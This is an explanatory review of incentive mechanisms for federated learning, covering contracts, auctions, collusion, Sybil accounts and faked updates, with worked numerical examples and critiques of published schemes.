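If the server knew everyone's bias, it would admit everybody but take samples only from those with the best data. The others would receive the model for nothing. Each contributor's quota, in a slightly simplified version of the best scheme, would be

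average quota + (2*a*/*c*) × (own bias − average bias of contributors),

where *a* is the value of accuracy and *c* is the cost of a sample. Participants with better data have smaller quotas, because they would do well on their own and would leave if the server demanded more.

Now suppose the server has to ask participants about their data and applies the same formula to the answers. Everyone can reduce their quota by claiming to have good data. Take three contributors with biases of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, where 0.1 is the lowest value that anyone can plausibly claim, and leave aside members who receive the model without contributing. The coalition then falls apart in steps:

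1. All three claim a bias of 0.1, so they get equal quotas. The shared model has an average bias of 0.2.
2. The participant with the best data is now worse off by 0.2*a* than if it trained alone. It has to contribute as much as the others, and their data make its model worse. It leaves.
3. The average bias of the remaining two is 0.25. The participant with a bias of 0.2 is now worse off by 0.1*a* than on its own, and it leaves too.
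4. Only the participant with the worst data remains, and a coalition of one is no better than training alone.

Capitaine and colleagues prove that this happens in general. A participant's gain over training alone is proportional to the difference between its own understatement of its bias and the average understatement across the coalition's samples. Not everyone can understate by more than the average, so each participant tries to outdo the others until all of them claim the lowest possible value. The only stable outcomes are an empty coalition and one that contains only the worst member. Economists call this process *unravelling*, which George Akerlof described in 1970 for used cars. Buyers who cannot judge quality offer an average price, owners of good cars withdraw, and the average falls further.

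In the two-cost example, a participant that took the wrong offer cost the server money. Here, a participant that lies makes the model worse, and others leave because the model is their reward. The theorem applies to a server that ignores incentive compatibility and accepts participants' reports as true, so it does not show that every scheme must fail when quality is hidden.

### Two ways to stop the unravelling

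One remedy is the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule*, which pays participants who improve the model and charges those who harm it, according to the difference their presence makes to everyone else. This aligns each participant's interest with the group's. Capitaine and colleagues show that at least one participant has to receive a payment, so a server without money cannot use the rule. Such a server can punish participants by giving them a worse model, but it cannot give anyone more than the best model.

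Even a server with money must know what accuracy is worth to each participant. It must also base payments on the real effect of each participant's data. If it calculated that effect from declared quality, participants could raise their own payments by overstating their quality. The server would need to measure the model's performance with and without each participant instead. A similar problem arises in the data auction in *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026). Sellers do best by bidding their true costs when the buyer knows the quality of each seller's data, but the same auction no longer guarantees honesty when sellers report their own quality.

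The other remedy doesn't involve payment. The server asks each participant who joins for a small batch of samples and estimates the bias itself, instead of relying on the participant to report it. It also needs some samples from the target distribution. If the task has two classes, the server can flip the labels in the participant's batch, mix the batch with the target samples and train a classifier on the mixture. If the participant's data match the target, the flipped labels contradict the target labels and no classifier can fit both. The better the classifier fits the mixture, the more biased the participant's data are.

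The estimate is imprecise, so the server errs on the side of a smaller quota, treating the participant's data as slightly better than measured and everyone else's as slightly worse. This keeps measurement errors from driving good participants away. Capitaine and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a coalition of all participants is then stable. Everyone staying out is also stable, because nobody gains by joining alone, so the server may still have to get the group started.

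This scheme works even if participants don't know the quality of their own data, which is an advantage over any scheme that requires them to report it. But they have to hand over raw samples, which federated learning is meant to avoid. The proof also assumes that they pick those samples at random, though a participant with poor data would do better to send its most representative ones.

*Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* (Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that participants report truthfully. Its scheme, designed for organisations, also rewards participants only with the model. Each participant tells the server how its benefit depends on its weight in the average, and the minimum benefit for which it will stay. The server then looks for weights that keep as many participants as possible. If it can't satisfy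 anyone, it picks one participant at random and favours it in that round. An appendix discusses inflated minimums. Capitaine and colleagues' result shows why the assumption of truthful reports matters, since a participant that gains weight by exaggerating its demands has an incentive to do so.

### Why the answers differ

*Paid with Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a server can also handle hidden costs when the model is the only reward, so money alone does not explain the difference between the two studies. Its coordinator knows the number of participants and the probability of each cost, as Ding and colleagues' third server does. If the coordinator could see each participant's cost, it would give everyone the best model and ask each participant for the most data they would contribute before preferring to train alone. When costs are hidden, low-cost participants could pretend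 to have high costs and get the same model for less data. The coordinator therefore offers a menu in which a smaller contribution earns a less accurate model.

Wang and colleagues point out two ways in which models differ from money as rewards. Copies are free, so the coordinator would give everyone a good model if that didn't tempt low-cost participants to contribute less. The coordinator also can't promise a particular accuracy in advance, because accuracy depends on how many participants of each type join. Participants therefore choose between uncertain rewards. Wang and colleagues also find that without a contract, hidden costs can lead to nobody contributing.

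The menu works because a low-cost participant will do more than a high-cost one for the same improvement in the model. In Capitaine and colleagues' setting, participants differ only in how well they would do alone. They all have the same cost and value accuracy equally, so they rank any two offers the same way and a menu cannot sort them. For the same reason, a menu cannot separate good data from poor data that cost the same to use.

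A flat price per sample would not change this, because participants with poor data would find it as attractive as those with good data. The server needs to base the reward on measured quality, so it must be able to measure quality. Ding and colleagues' server has an easier task. It doesn't need to know how fast a participant is, because lateness alone disqualifies an upload, and participants with high costs decline the offer on their own.

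### The price of a wrong prior

The server's probabilities, assumed correct so far, may be wrong. Suppose that the server in the two-cost example designs its menu for equal numbers of low-cost and high-cost participants, but 90 per cent have the low cost. It earns 14.22 on each low-cost participant and 7.11 on each high-cost one, an average of 13.51. With the best menu for this population, whose small item is 0.13 units, it would average 14.55.

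The next table shows the average profit per participant for different combinations of what the server expects and what is true.

| Server's menu | True share of low-cost participants: 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for 10% | **8.42** | 10.19 | 11.97 |
| Designed for 50% | 7.82 | **10.67** | 13.51 |
| Designed for 90% | 3.97 | 9.26 | **14.55** |
| Complete information | 8.80 | 12.00 | 15.20 |

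When 90 per cent of participants have the low cost, a server with the right prior earns 0.65 less than one with complete information. If it designs the menu for an equal mix instead, it earns a further 1.03 less, so it loses more from the wrong prior than from not knowing each participant's type. The loss also depends on the direction of the error. A server that expects 90 per cent and finds 10 per cent earns less than half of what it could have earned, because the item meant for high-cost participants, now the majority, is so small that they supply almost no data. The menu for an equal mix never earns more than 1.03 less than the best menu for the actual mix.

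In all of these cases participants still choose the item meant for them, because the conditions for individual rationality and incentive compatibility contain the costs but not the probabilities. A server with a wrong prior therefore buys the wrong quantities from them.

A mistake about the costs themselves is more serious. If the low cost is really 1.2 instead of 1, the large item pays 17.78 for work that costs 19.20. Low-cost participants then join the others in choosing the small item, which earns them 1.42. The server's average profit drops from 10.67 to 7.11, while a menu designed for the true costs would earn 9.52. If the high cost is 2.5 instead of 2, high-cost participants decline both items and the server loses half of its population.

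### Where a first prior could come from

Ding and colleagues suggest that the server could use market research to learn how many participants are of each type, or the probability of each type. *Trade Privacy for Utility* (2023) objects that their contract and others like it depend on prior knowledge of participants' private information. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the server's lack of information to privacy rules, which also make it harder to gather the observations needed to form a prior. If the server surveyed participants, those who expected their answers to affect their pay would overstate their costs.

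Participants' choices are better evidence than their statements. In the two-cost example, a server could offer its first 100 participants the menu designed for an equal mix and count how many take the large item. If the true share is 90 per cent, the count will typically be within about 3 points of that. The trial costs the server about 1.03 per participant, or roughly 103 in all, which is the profit it makes on seven participants. If the server then estimated the share at 87 per cent, its profit would be only 0.01 per participant lower than with the best menu.

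The server loses little from such a trial if it already knows which costs are possible, so that it can offer each type of participant an item they will accept, and if it has many participants who will not deal with it again. The second condition fits phones better than hospitals.

Tan and colleagues let the server learn about individual participants during training. The server starts by treating ten types as equally likely. Halfway through 50 rounds, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that a participant belongs to each type, and offers new terms if enough of the budget remains and the model is improving. A participant who rejects the new terms keeps the old ones.

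In a simulation with 45 participants, Tan and colleagues compared this scheme with a fixed contract. With non-identically distributed data, the server's utility was higher under the revised contract, by 11.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 4.5 per cent on MNIST. With identically distributed data, the gain was 28 per cent on CIFAR-10 but under 1 per cent on MNIST.

These results don't show that the scheme can recover from a wrong prior. The experimenters assigned each simulated participant to one of the ten types with equal probability, so the server's prior about the population was right, and the gains must have come from better information about individuals. To apply Bayes' rule, the server must also know how likely each type is to produce the behavior the server observes, and a server that has never seen any participants would have to guess this.

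### Ignorance on both sides

A server that doesn't know the distribution of types could also experiment with prices. *DaringFed* (Xin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting where participants arrive one at a time and the server makes each an offer. The server doesn't know how much computing power participants have, or even how it is distributed. Participants don't know how much bandwidth the server will give them for uploading, which affects their costs.

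The server learns from acceptances and refusals. It divides the range of computing power into small steps and tries each one as a threshold, offering a reward that only participants above the threshold would accept. For each threshold, it records the share of participants who joined and adds a bonus to that share. The bonus is larger the less often the server has tried the threshold, which makes it return to thresholds it has not tested enough. Over time, its estimates approach the actual distribution of computing power.

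The server decides how much to tell participants about bandwidth. It can send vague signals that make joining look attractive, but it cannot lie, because the signals must be correct on average given what participants already believe. This technique, *Bayesian persuasion*, requires participants to have a prior about the server's bandwidth.

Xin and colleagues prove that the final reward costs the server at most two steps more than the best possible one, where a step is 0.01 in their simulation. The bound covers the loss from considering only a limited set of rewards, but not what the server spends on bad offers while it is learning. In tests with simulated participants, the full scheme reached 64.4 per cent accuracy on handwritten characters, compared with 43.1 per cent for a version with a constant reward and no signals. On CIFAR-10 the difference was only 3 percentage points.

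Under this scheme the server doesn't need a prior, but it still needs a cost formula. The formula converts computing power and bandwidth into cost, is the same for everyone, and is known to the server and all participants. The example with a cost of 1.2 suggests that a lot might depend on this shared formula.

Participants may also know little about each other. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects*, model participants who want the trained model but can't see who else will join. In their formula for linear models, the error of the shared model has two parts. Random noise in the data contributes less as more participants join, while differences between participants contribute more. If *K* participants hold equal amounts of data, the error is

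*V* + (*S* − *V*)/*K*,

where *S* is the error of a participant training alone and *V* measures how much participants differ from each other. If *S* is larger than *V*, every additional participant improves the model. If *S* is smaller, every additional participant makes it worse.

Whether joining is worthwhile therefore depends on who else joins, which each participant has to guess. Li and colleagues let participants buy the finished model instead of helping to train it. The buyers' payments fund rewards for those who train, and the server sets both the price and the rewards to steer participants towards the best combination. The server then does much of the predicting that participants would otherwise have to do, so it needs to know how many participants have each size of dataset, what taking part costs them and how much they value a better model.

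## How does an auction set pay when costs are unknown?

To write a menu of contracts, a server has to know which costs are possible and how common each one is. In an auction it can learn what it needs from the bids.

In an example auction, five participants have costs of 1, 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 and 2 per unit. Each can supply 4 units, and the server has enough bandwidth for two of them. It asks everyone for a sealed bid, a price per unit that the other bidders don't see. It hires the two lowest bidders and pays each the third-lowest bid. If all five bid their true costs, the third-lowest bid is 1.5, so each winner gets 1.5 × 4 = 6. The work costs the winners 4 and 4.8, which leaves them profits of 2 and 1.2. Four units are worth 16 to the server, so it makes 10 on each winner and 20 in all.

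This is an extension of the *second-price auction*, in which a buyer with a single job gives it to the lowest bidder and pays the second-lowest bid. In both, a participant's bid affects whether it wins, but not how much it is paid for winning. The participant with a cost of 1 wins with any bid below 1.5 and receives 6 whichever of those bids it makes. If it bids 1.6, it loses a job that would have earned it a profit of 2. The participant with a cost of 1.8 could win by bidding 1.1, but the third-lowest bid would then be 1.2, and it would receive 4.8 for work that costs it 7.2.

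The same reasoning works for any set of rival bids, so each participant does best by bidding its true cost, and neither the participants nor the server needs a prior. But the server pays the two winners 12 in total, whereas it would pay 8.8 if it knew their costs. The difference of 3.2 is their information rent.

### Where a prior comes back in

The server may want to set a *reserve price*, the most it will pay per unit. If it announces a reserve of 1.3 before the bidding, the same two participants win, but they receive 1.3 per unit instead of 1.5, and the server's profit rises from 20 to 21.6. With a reserve of 1.1, only the cheapest participant accepts, and the profit falls to 11.6. Truthful bidding is still best for participants in both cases, but the server can choose a good reserve only if it knows roughly what their costs are. It could estimate them from bids in earlier auctions, but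 participants who expect to be hired again would then have a reason to bid high at first.

The theory of the best reserve uses a *virtual cost*, which is a participant's cost plus a surcharge for the rent that hiring it creates. Xu, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *JSAM*, write it as

*c* + *F*(*c*)/*f*(*c*),

where *F*(*c*) is the share of participants with a cost of at most *c* and *f*(*c*) is the density of participants at *c*. The surcharge is the counterpart of the one in the two-item menu, for costs that can take any value. If costs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, a participant with a cost of 1.5 has a virtual cost of 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. A server to which a unit is worth 2 should therefore refuse to pay more than 1.5. Both *F* and *f* come from the server's prior.

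Bidders need a prior in a *first-price auction*, where the server pays each winner its own bid. A participant that bids its true cost earns nothing, so it has to bid higher and guess how much higher it can go before it loses. Suppose the five participants know that costs are spread evenly between 1 and 2. In equilibrium, where each bid is the best response to how the others bid, they bid as follows.

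| Cost | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price bid | 1.40 | 1.46 | 1.64 | 1.85 | 2.00 |

The same two participants win, and they receive 5.60 and 5.84. But if the cheapest participant wrongly believes that costs range from 1 to 3, it bids 1.80 and loses. The server then hires the participants with costs of 1.2 and 1.5 and pays more for the same work.

### Bidding on quality as well as price

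In the example, the server fixed the quantity at 4 units for everyone. With complete information, it would have bought 16 units from the participant with a cost of 1. The server can get closer to this by letting participants propose quantities along with prices. *FMore* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) does this with a model that economist Yeon-Koo Che published in 1993 for government contracts, in which bidders compete on quality and price.

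Before each round of training, the server announces a scoring rule, *s*(*q*) − *p*, where *q* is what a participant offers, such as data, bandwidth and computing power, and *p* is the price it asks. The server hires the *K* participants with the highest scores. Participants can propose any combination, unlike under Kang and colleagues' menu.

Under Che's first theorem, participants choose quality separately from price. Each offers the quality that maximises *s*(*q*) minus its own cost, then decides how much profit to ask for. Suppose the scoring rule in the example is the server's true value, 8√*q* − *p*. If the participant with a cost of 1 per unit offers 4 units for 6, it scores 10 and makes a profit of 2. If it offers 16 units for 22, it also scores 10 but makes a profit of 6. Offering 16 units is the most profitable way to reach any score, so the participant can choose the quantity without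 knowing anything about its rivals.

The best quantities are the ones a server with complete information would buy: 16 units at a cost of 1 per unit, 11.1 at 1.2 and 7.1 at 1.5. If the server pays each of the two winners the amount that makes its score equal the third-best, the server's profit is 21.3, compared with 20 when everyone supplies 4 units. A server with a prior over costs could earn more by announcing a scoring rule that undervalues data, for the same reason that the best menu asks high-cost participants for less data.

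FMore uses first-price payment, so participants must also work out a price. The equilibrium price is the participant's cost plus

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*u*</sup> *g*(*x*)/*g*(*u*) d*x*,

where *u* is the highest score the participant could offer without making a loss and *g*(*u*) is its probability of winning. The integral is its profit if it wins. Zeng and colleagues prove that the expected profit falls as more participants compete and rises as the server hires more of them. They solve the equation numerically, because it has no simple solution in general.

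#### The printed winning probability

The formula for *g* appears to contain a mistake. With *N* bidders and *K* winners, it is printed as

*g* = Σ<sub>*i*=1</sub><sup>*K*</sup> (1 − *H*)<sup>*i*−1</sup> *H*<sup>*N*−*i*</sup>,

where *H* is the probability that a given rival scores lower. Suppose that there are three bidders and two winners, and that *H* is 1/2. The formula gives 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. But a bidder loses only if both rivals score higher, which has a probability of 1/4, so its true chance of winning is 3/4. The formula counts the case in which one particular rival scores higher, although either of them could. Each term needs a binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose which *i* − 1 of the *N* − 1 rivals score higher.

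The error lowers the prices participants ask. With five bidders, two winners and costs spread evenly between 1 and 2, the participant with a cost of 1 should ask 20.34 for its 16 units. With the printed formula it would ask 18.92 and lose a third of its profit. The same participants would win, because better-placed ones would still score higher. If the simulated participants used the printed formula, payments in the simulation were too low, but the model accuracy results would not change.

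### What FMore's results measure

Zeng and colleagues (2020) simulated FMore with 100 participants, of whom the server hired 20 per round. Each participant's score was its data size multiplied by the share of data categories it held, minus its price. FMore needed 51.3 per cent fewer rounds on average than random selection to reach a set accuracy. The reduction ranged from 42 per cent on pictures of clothing to 68 per cent on news headlines.

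FMore was also run on a cluster of 32 machines, with one acting as the server and 31 as participants. After 20 rounds on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 59.9 per cent, reported as 44.9 per cent higher than with random selection. If that increase is relative, random selection reached about 41 per cent. Total training time was 38.4 per cent shorter than with random selection. FMore reached 50 per cent accuracy in 8 rounds and 428 seconds, while random selection took 17 rounds and 1,553 seconds.

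These gains come from choosing participants with more data, more varied data and faster machines. They are little evidence of the payments' effect, because the participants on the cluster chose their resources at random in each round instead of responding to a price. If every participant has little data, always hiring the highest scorers may also make the model overfit to the few that keep winning. For this case, Zeng and colleagues propose going down the ranking and admitting each participant with a fixed probability until there are *K* of them, which makes the data more varied but slows training.

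### Trusting participants to deliver

Participants in FMore must know their own cost and the distribution of everyone's costs, which they are supposed to learn from historical data. A phone that takes part only once has no such history. The server can run the auction without the distribution, but it does need assurance that the winners have what they offered. Zeng and colleagues assume that participants "will provide what they bid", mention a blacklist for those who don't, and set aside collusion and bidding under false names.

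FMore's proof of incentive compatibility shows only that participants gain nothing by understating their quality, since this lowers their score and with it their chance of winning. The proof doesn't cover overstating, which raises the score. The paper is also inconsistent about when winners are paid. In the text, they receive their money after uploading the trained model, but in the pseudocode the server sends it along with the model to be trained.

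In the first example, the winner with a cost of 1 per unit earns 2 if it trains on all 4 units, but 5 if it trains on only 1 and still collects the full payment of 6.

Skipping work also changes who wins. Suppose that the participant with a cost of 2 per unit plans to train on only 1 of the 4 units it claims to supply. The job then costs it 2 in total, so its best bid is 0.5 per claimed unit. It wins, along with the participant whose cost is 1, and displaces the honest participant whose cost is 1.2. The third-lowest bid is now 1.2, so each winner receives 4.8, which leaves the dishonest winner a profit of 2.8 and the honest one 0.8. The server's profit falls from 20 to 14.4, because it gets 5 units of training instead of 8. The auction therefore favours participants who plan to skip work, unless the server can detect it or make it unprofitable. One way to do this is to pay after performance,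 as *Auction-Based Ex-Post-Payment Incentive Mechanism Design for Horizontal Federated Learning* (Zhang, Wu and Pan, 2022) does.

### When pay depends on reported quality

*An Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning in Wireless Cellular network* (Le, Tran and colleagues, 2020) describes an auction for a mobile network whose base station acts as the server. Each participant submits one or more bids. A bid states how many radio sub-channels and antennas the participant wants to use, how accurately it will solve its local training problem, and what this costs. Participants work out their bids by minimising their energy use within a time limit.

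The server aims to choose the winners with the largest total value minus cost, using a limited number of channels and antennas, but finding the best combination is computationally hard. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, which pays participants for the difference they make to everyone else, guarantees truthful bids only if the server finds that combination. Le and colleagues therefore have the server rank bids by value minus cost per unit of radio resources and accept them from the top until the resources run out. The server pays each winner the *critical value*, the highest cost the winner could have claimed and still won.

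In simulations with 10 to 50 participants, this method came close to the best possible total and produced up to 400 per cent more than selling the channels at fixed prices. The simulated participants were honest, so the comparison only tests how the channels were allocated.

Suppose the server has room for one participant. Participant A's work is worth 10 to the server and costs 4, and B's is worth 9 and costs 5. A wins because its value minus its cost is 6, while B's is 4. A could have claimed a cost of up to 6 and still beaten B, so the server pays it 6 and A makes a profit of 2. As long as A wins, its claimed cost doesn't affect its pay, so it does best to report its cost honestly. But its pay is its claimed value minus the 4 that B would have added, so each unit by which A exaggerates its value raises its pay by one unit. If A exaggerates its accuracy so that its work seems to be worth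 13, the server pays it 9 and its profit rises to 5.

Le and colleagues call the auction truthful and describe no check of the reported accuracy. The server couldn't easily make one, because the accuracy refers to a training problem defined by the participant's own data. (As printed, the value to the server also rises with *ε*, although a smaller *ε* means a more accurate solution earlier in the paper. The example assumes that the server values accuracy.)

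A more recent auction for smart vehicles has the same weakness. In *Long-Term Client Selection for Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the server counts how much data of each category the model has trained on so far. Vehicles report how many samples of each category they hold, their computing cost and the state of their wireless channel. The server then favours vehicles that hold the categories it lacks. It selects vehicles before training starts, so no vehicle trains a model that the server will discard. In simulations, the scheme needed 20 to 75 per cent as many rounds as other methods to reach its target accuracy.

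Each winner pays a deposit before training and collects a preset reward after it uploads its model, so a vehicle that drops out loses the deposit. The server calculates the deposit from the reward, so the reward cancels out and the winner's profit equals the amount by which it raises total value minus cost, as in the example with A and B. A vehicle that reports more valuable data therefore receives more money.

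Tan and colleagues reply that vehicles can't predict which categories are scarce, because they know neither the other vehicles' data nor who won the previous round. But the server sends the current model to every vehicle, which could test it on its own samples to see which categories the model handles badly. A vehicle can also gain by exaggerating without this knowledge. In their formula, the value per sample falls if a vehicle claims far more samples than the server wants, but never to zero, so a large enough claim still raises the total value.

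### Auctions for privacy

Two auctions from 2026 deal with the cost of losing privacy. Both use *differential privacy*, in which each participant adds random noise to its update. A number called *ε* limits how much the update can reveal about any one sample, and a smaller *ε* requires more noise. In both auctions, a participant's cost is *ε* multiplied by the value it places on its privacy.

*Privacy as Commodity* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the server a fixed budget. The server ranks participants by the privacy values they report and hires as many as it can afford, starting with the lowest. It pays each winner according to the first losing report, or an equal share of the budget if that is less. With privacy values of 1, 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 and 2 and a budget of 1.2, the server hires two participants. Each adds the noise for an *ε* of 1/3 and receives 1.5 × 1/3 = 0.5. Like the first example,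 this auction needs no prior.

Sun and colleagues also train a neural network, MFG-RegretNet, to choose winners and payments. The network sets pay by multiplying each bid by a learned factor, so a participant could try to raise its pay by bidding higher. Training penalizes the network whenever a bidder could gain by misreporting. Sun and colleagues prove truthfulness only for the simple auction and describe the network as approximately truthful. The network needs no formula for the distribution of privacy values, but it still relies on prior information because it learns from examples of those values. *Toward an Automated Auction Framework for Wireless Federated Learning Services Market* (2019) had already paired a conventional auction with a learned one.

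Xu and colleagues do use a prior. Their server collects participants' reported privacy values and converts them into virtual costs. From these it sets how often to select each participant, how much noise each should add and a single payment to each for the whole training. It selects the participant with the lowest virtual cost most often, gives those in the middle an equal chance and excludes those with the highest. The server has to fix the selection probabilities in advance because each use of a participant's data adds to its privacy loss. In experiments with 100 participants, the resulting model was up to 15 per cent more accurate than with methods that select everyone in proportion to the amount of data they hold. Truthful reporting is best for a participant only on average over the distribution of the others' values.

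In both schemes, participants add the noise themselves. A participant that adds more than agreed keeps more privacy and receives the same pay, but makes the model worse. The auctions elicit the price participants put on their privacy, but the server needs another way to check whether they added the agreed amount of noise.

| Auction | What participants report | Who needs a prior | What the server must be able to observe |
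|---|---|---|---|
| Third-lowest price | Cost per unit | Nobody | How much data each winner trained on |
| Zeng and colleagues (FMore) | Resources and price | Participants | Whether the declared resources exist and are used |
| Le and colleagues | Channels, antennas, accuracy, cost | Nobody | Accuracy of local training |
| Tan and colleagues | Samples per category, computing cost, channel state | Nobody | Samples per category, channel state, arrival of the model |
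| Sun and colleagues, simple auction | Privacy value and *ε* | Nobody | Noise added |
| Xu and colleagues | Privacy value | Server and participants | Noise added |

### Collusion

The argument for truthful bidding assumes that each participant acts alone. In the first example, the participant with a cost of 1.5 loses and earns nothing. If it agrees to stay out, the third-lowest bid becomes 1.8 and each winner receives 7.2 instead of 6. The two winners together gain 2.4, which they can share with the participant that stayed out. If the participant with a cost of 1.8 also stays out, the price rises to 2 and the total gain to 4.

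The agreement is easy to keep because a participant that breaks it and bids 1.5 loses the auction anyway. In a first-price auction, the winners would have to raise their own bids to almost 1.8, and the participant with a cost of 1.5 could then break the agreement, bid 1.7 and win. First-price auctions are therefore harder to rig, but bidders need a prior to take part.

Tu and colleagues note that collusion is a problem for auction-based payment schemes. Sun and colleagues assume that participants don't collude and leave collusion to future work. They also assume that the auctioneer follows the rules and keeps bids secret. An auctioneer that leaked bids could help a group to coordinate.

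A reserve price limits how much collusion can raise the price, even if nobody detects it. With a reserve of 1.6, the group in the example could raise the price only from 1.5 to 1.6. Collusion is probably less of a threat among millions of phone owners who don't know each other than among five hospitals that do.

### One participant with several names

A participant can use false identities to bid several times. In the first example, an extra bid can never raise the third-lowest bid, so a participant cannot raise the price by inventing rivals, but it can profit by selling the same work twice. Suppose the participant with a cost of 1 opens a second account and both accounts win. The third-lowest bid is now 1.2, so each account receives 4.8. If the participant trains once and submits slightly altered copies of the result, its profit is 9.6 − 4 = 5.6 instead of 2. The server loses the data of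 the participant it would otherwise have hired.

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, a participant can earn more by posing as several bidders, even if it does all the work it is paid for. Suppose the server needs both halves of a job, and one participant can do each half at a cost of 2. The only alternative is a rival that would do the whole job for 10. As a single bidder, the participant receives 10. As two bidders with half the job each, it receives 16. If either account were absent, the server would have to hire the rival, so each account receives 10 minus the other's cost of 2, which is 8.

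*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) introduced FoolsGold, a defence against attackers who use many accounts, known as *Sybils*, to corrupt a model. The server gives less weight to participants whose updates resemble one another. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested this defence with false accounts that trained on real records with the labels reversed. The model's score was the area under the curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With ten false accounts, the score fell to between 0.11 and 0.25 under several standard defences but stayed at 0.892 with FoolsGold. FoolsGold fails if the accounts make their updates look different. It could also reduce the weight of honest participants with similar data, and their pay if it depends on weight.

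The health-records study proposes to admit only participants with verified identities. The system rejected every false account, and the score was 0.873, compared with 0.874 without an attack. Verification is realistic for hospitals, but it requires someone to vouch for each one. It also doesn't make participants honest. When the two largest clients reversed their labels, the score ended as low as 0.204.

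*Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) takes a third approach and makes extra accounts expensive. Part of the reward depends on how much the combined update adds that is new, so splitting one update among several accounts doesn't change that part. Each account also earns a base reward, but it must put down a deposit at least as large and pay for a check of its device. The paper concludes that splitting is never profitable, but its proof counts the deposit as a cost. If accounts that appear honest get their deposits back, extra accounts are unprofitable only when the device check and tying up the deposit together cost more than the base reward.

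### Too few bidders, or too many buyers

An auction works badly with few bidders. If only the participants with costs of 1, 1.2 and 2 bid, the price is 2 and each winner receives 8 instead of 6. With two bidders for two jobs, no losing bid exists to set the price, so the server must rely on a reserve price, which requires a prior over costs. In Zeng and colleagues' simulation, raising the number of bidders from 50 to 100 reduced payments and cut the number of rounds needed to reach 84 per cent accuracy by 28 per cent.

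Most cross-silo projects have few possible participants. Even with many participants, competition can be weak when their data are non-identical, because participants compete only if the server can replace one with another. If just one hospital treats a rare disease, no other bid limits what it can ask for its records. Competition can also be weak when participants arrive one by one, because the server must decide on each with only the earlier bids to compare. *Online Auction-Based Incentive Mechanism Design for Horizontal Federated Learning with Budget Constraint* (Zhang, Wu and Pan, 2022) studies this case.

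The examples so far have one server. *Intelligent Agents for Auction-based Federated Learning*, a survey by Tang, Yu and colleagues (2024), criticises this assumption because many servers in a real marketplace may want the same participants. In a *forward auction*, servers bid for a participant and the highest bid wins. Suppose 4 units from the participant with a cost of 1 are worth 16 to one server and 10 to another. If the winner pays the second-highest bid, the participant receives 10 and makes a profit of 6, three times its profit in the reverse auction.

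When servers bid for participants, the servers have the hidden types, since each knows only how much it values a participant. FedBidder, one of the strategies Tang and colleagues describe, calculates a server's bid from the participant's data, their fit with the task, the remaining budget and the estimated chance that a given bid will win. That last estimate is a prior about how rival servers will bid. Servers can also collude by all bidding very low. In another scheme, MARL-AFL, each server has one software agent that chooses its bids and another that sets a minimum bid.

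Yang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning Incentive Mechanism under Buyers' Auction Market*, expect the balance of power to shift the other way, with the server dictating terms as more devices become capable of training and participants become plentiful. In their model, the server offers each participant an amount of work and a payment, and uses reputation to choose among those who accept. Although the paper calls this an auction, it is close to a menu of contracts. Each participant's efficiency is hidden, but everyone knows that efficiencies are spread evenly between 0 and 1. As in the two-item menu, only the most efficient participants supply the full amount.

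In the paper's experiments, hiding participants' efficiency from the server reduced its profit by at most 1.7 per cent. The paper's formulas imply a loss of 28 per cent with the constants used to derive the best offers. The loss shrinks when efficiency has little effect on cost, so it may have been small in the experiments because the participants were similar.

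## What stops a participant from taking the pay and skipping the work?

Menus and auctions determine who gets a job and at what price, but they don't ensure that the participant does the work, and faking an update takes little skill. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya describe participants who send back the server's own model unchanged, add a little random noise to it first, or submit the difference between the models from two consecutive rounds as if training had produced it.

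If participants can skip the work, a menu also no longer sorts them by cost. In the two-cost example, high-cost participants decline the 16-unit item because the work would cost them 32. A participant that plans to do nothing avoids that cost, so it takes the 16-unit item whatever its type.

### How often must the server catch a cheat?

The 16-unit item pays 17.78 and the work costs a low-cost participant 16, so an honest one keeps 1.78. Suppose that another low-cost participant does nothing, and that the server catches it with probability *q* and then withholds its pay. The cheat's expected profit is (1 − *q*) × 17.78. Honest work is at least as profitable if

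1.78 ≥ (1 − *q*) × 17.78,

which means that 1 − *q* is at most 0.1. The server must catch at least 90 per cent of cheats.

The threshold is the cost of the work divided by the pay, 16/17.78. A menu that leaves participants little rent therefore makes cheating harder to deter. High-cost participants receive 3.56 for work that costs them 3.56, so they gain by cheating unless the server catches every cheat. In the auction that pays the third-lowest price, the winners receive 6 for work that costs them 4 and 4.8, so the thresholds are 67 and 80 per cent.

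Higher pay lowers the detection rate needed to deter cheating, but it is expensive. If the test caught only half of the cheats, the server would have to pay 32 for the 16 units, which is their full value to the server.

Tests also reject some honest updates. For honest work to be worthwhile, the pay multiplied by the difference between an honest update's chance of passing and a fake one's has to cover the cost of the work. If a test catches every fake but rejects one honest update in ten, an honest participant paid 17.78 for passing expects 0.9 × 17.78 = 16, which only just covers its cost. Under secure aggregation, the server cannot test individual updates. A blacklist adds to the penalty only for participants who expect to return.

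### Paying for a measured result

The server can also pay for the quality of the model it receives instead of trying to catch cheats. Ananthakrishnan, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Delegating Data Collection in Decentralized Machine Learning*, study a server that hires one participant to collect data and train a classifier. The server cannot see how many samples the participant collects (a hidden action), and it doesn't know the lowest error any model could reach on the task (which they call a *hidden state*). If the model scores 70 per cent, the server can't tell whether the participant was lazy or the task is hard.

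Their model of learning is

expected accuracy = 1 − *b* − *d*/*n<sup>p</sup>*,

where *n* is the number of samples, *b* is the lowest reachable error, *d* is larger for more complex models, and *p* determines how quickly extra data reduce the error. The server's profit is the accuracy minus *β* times the payment, where *β* is its weight on money.

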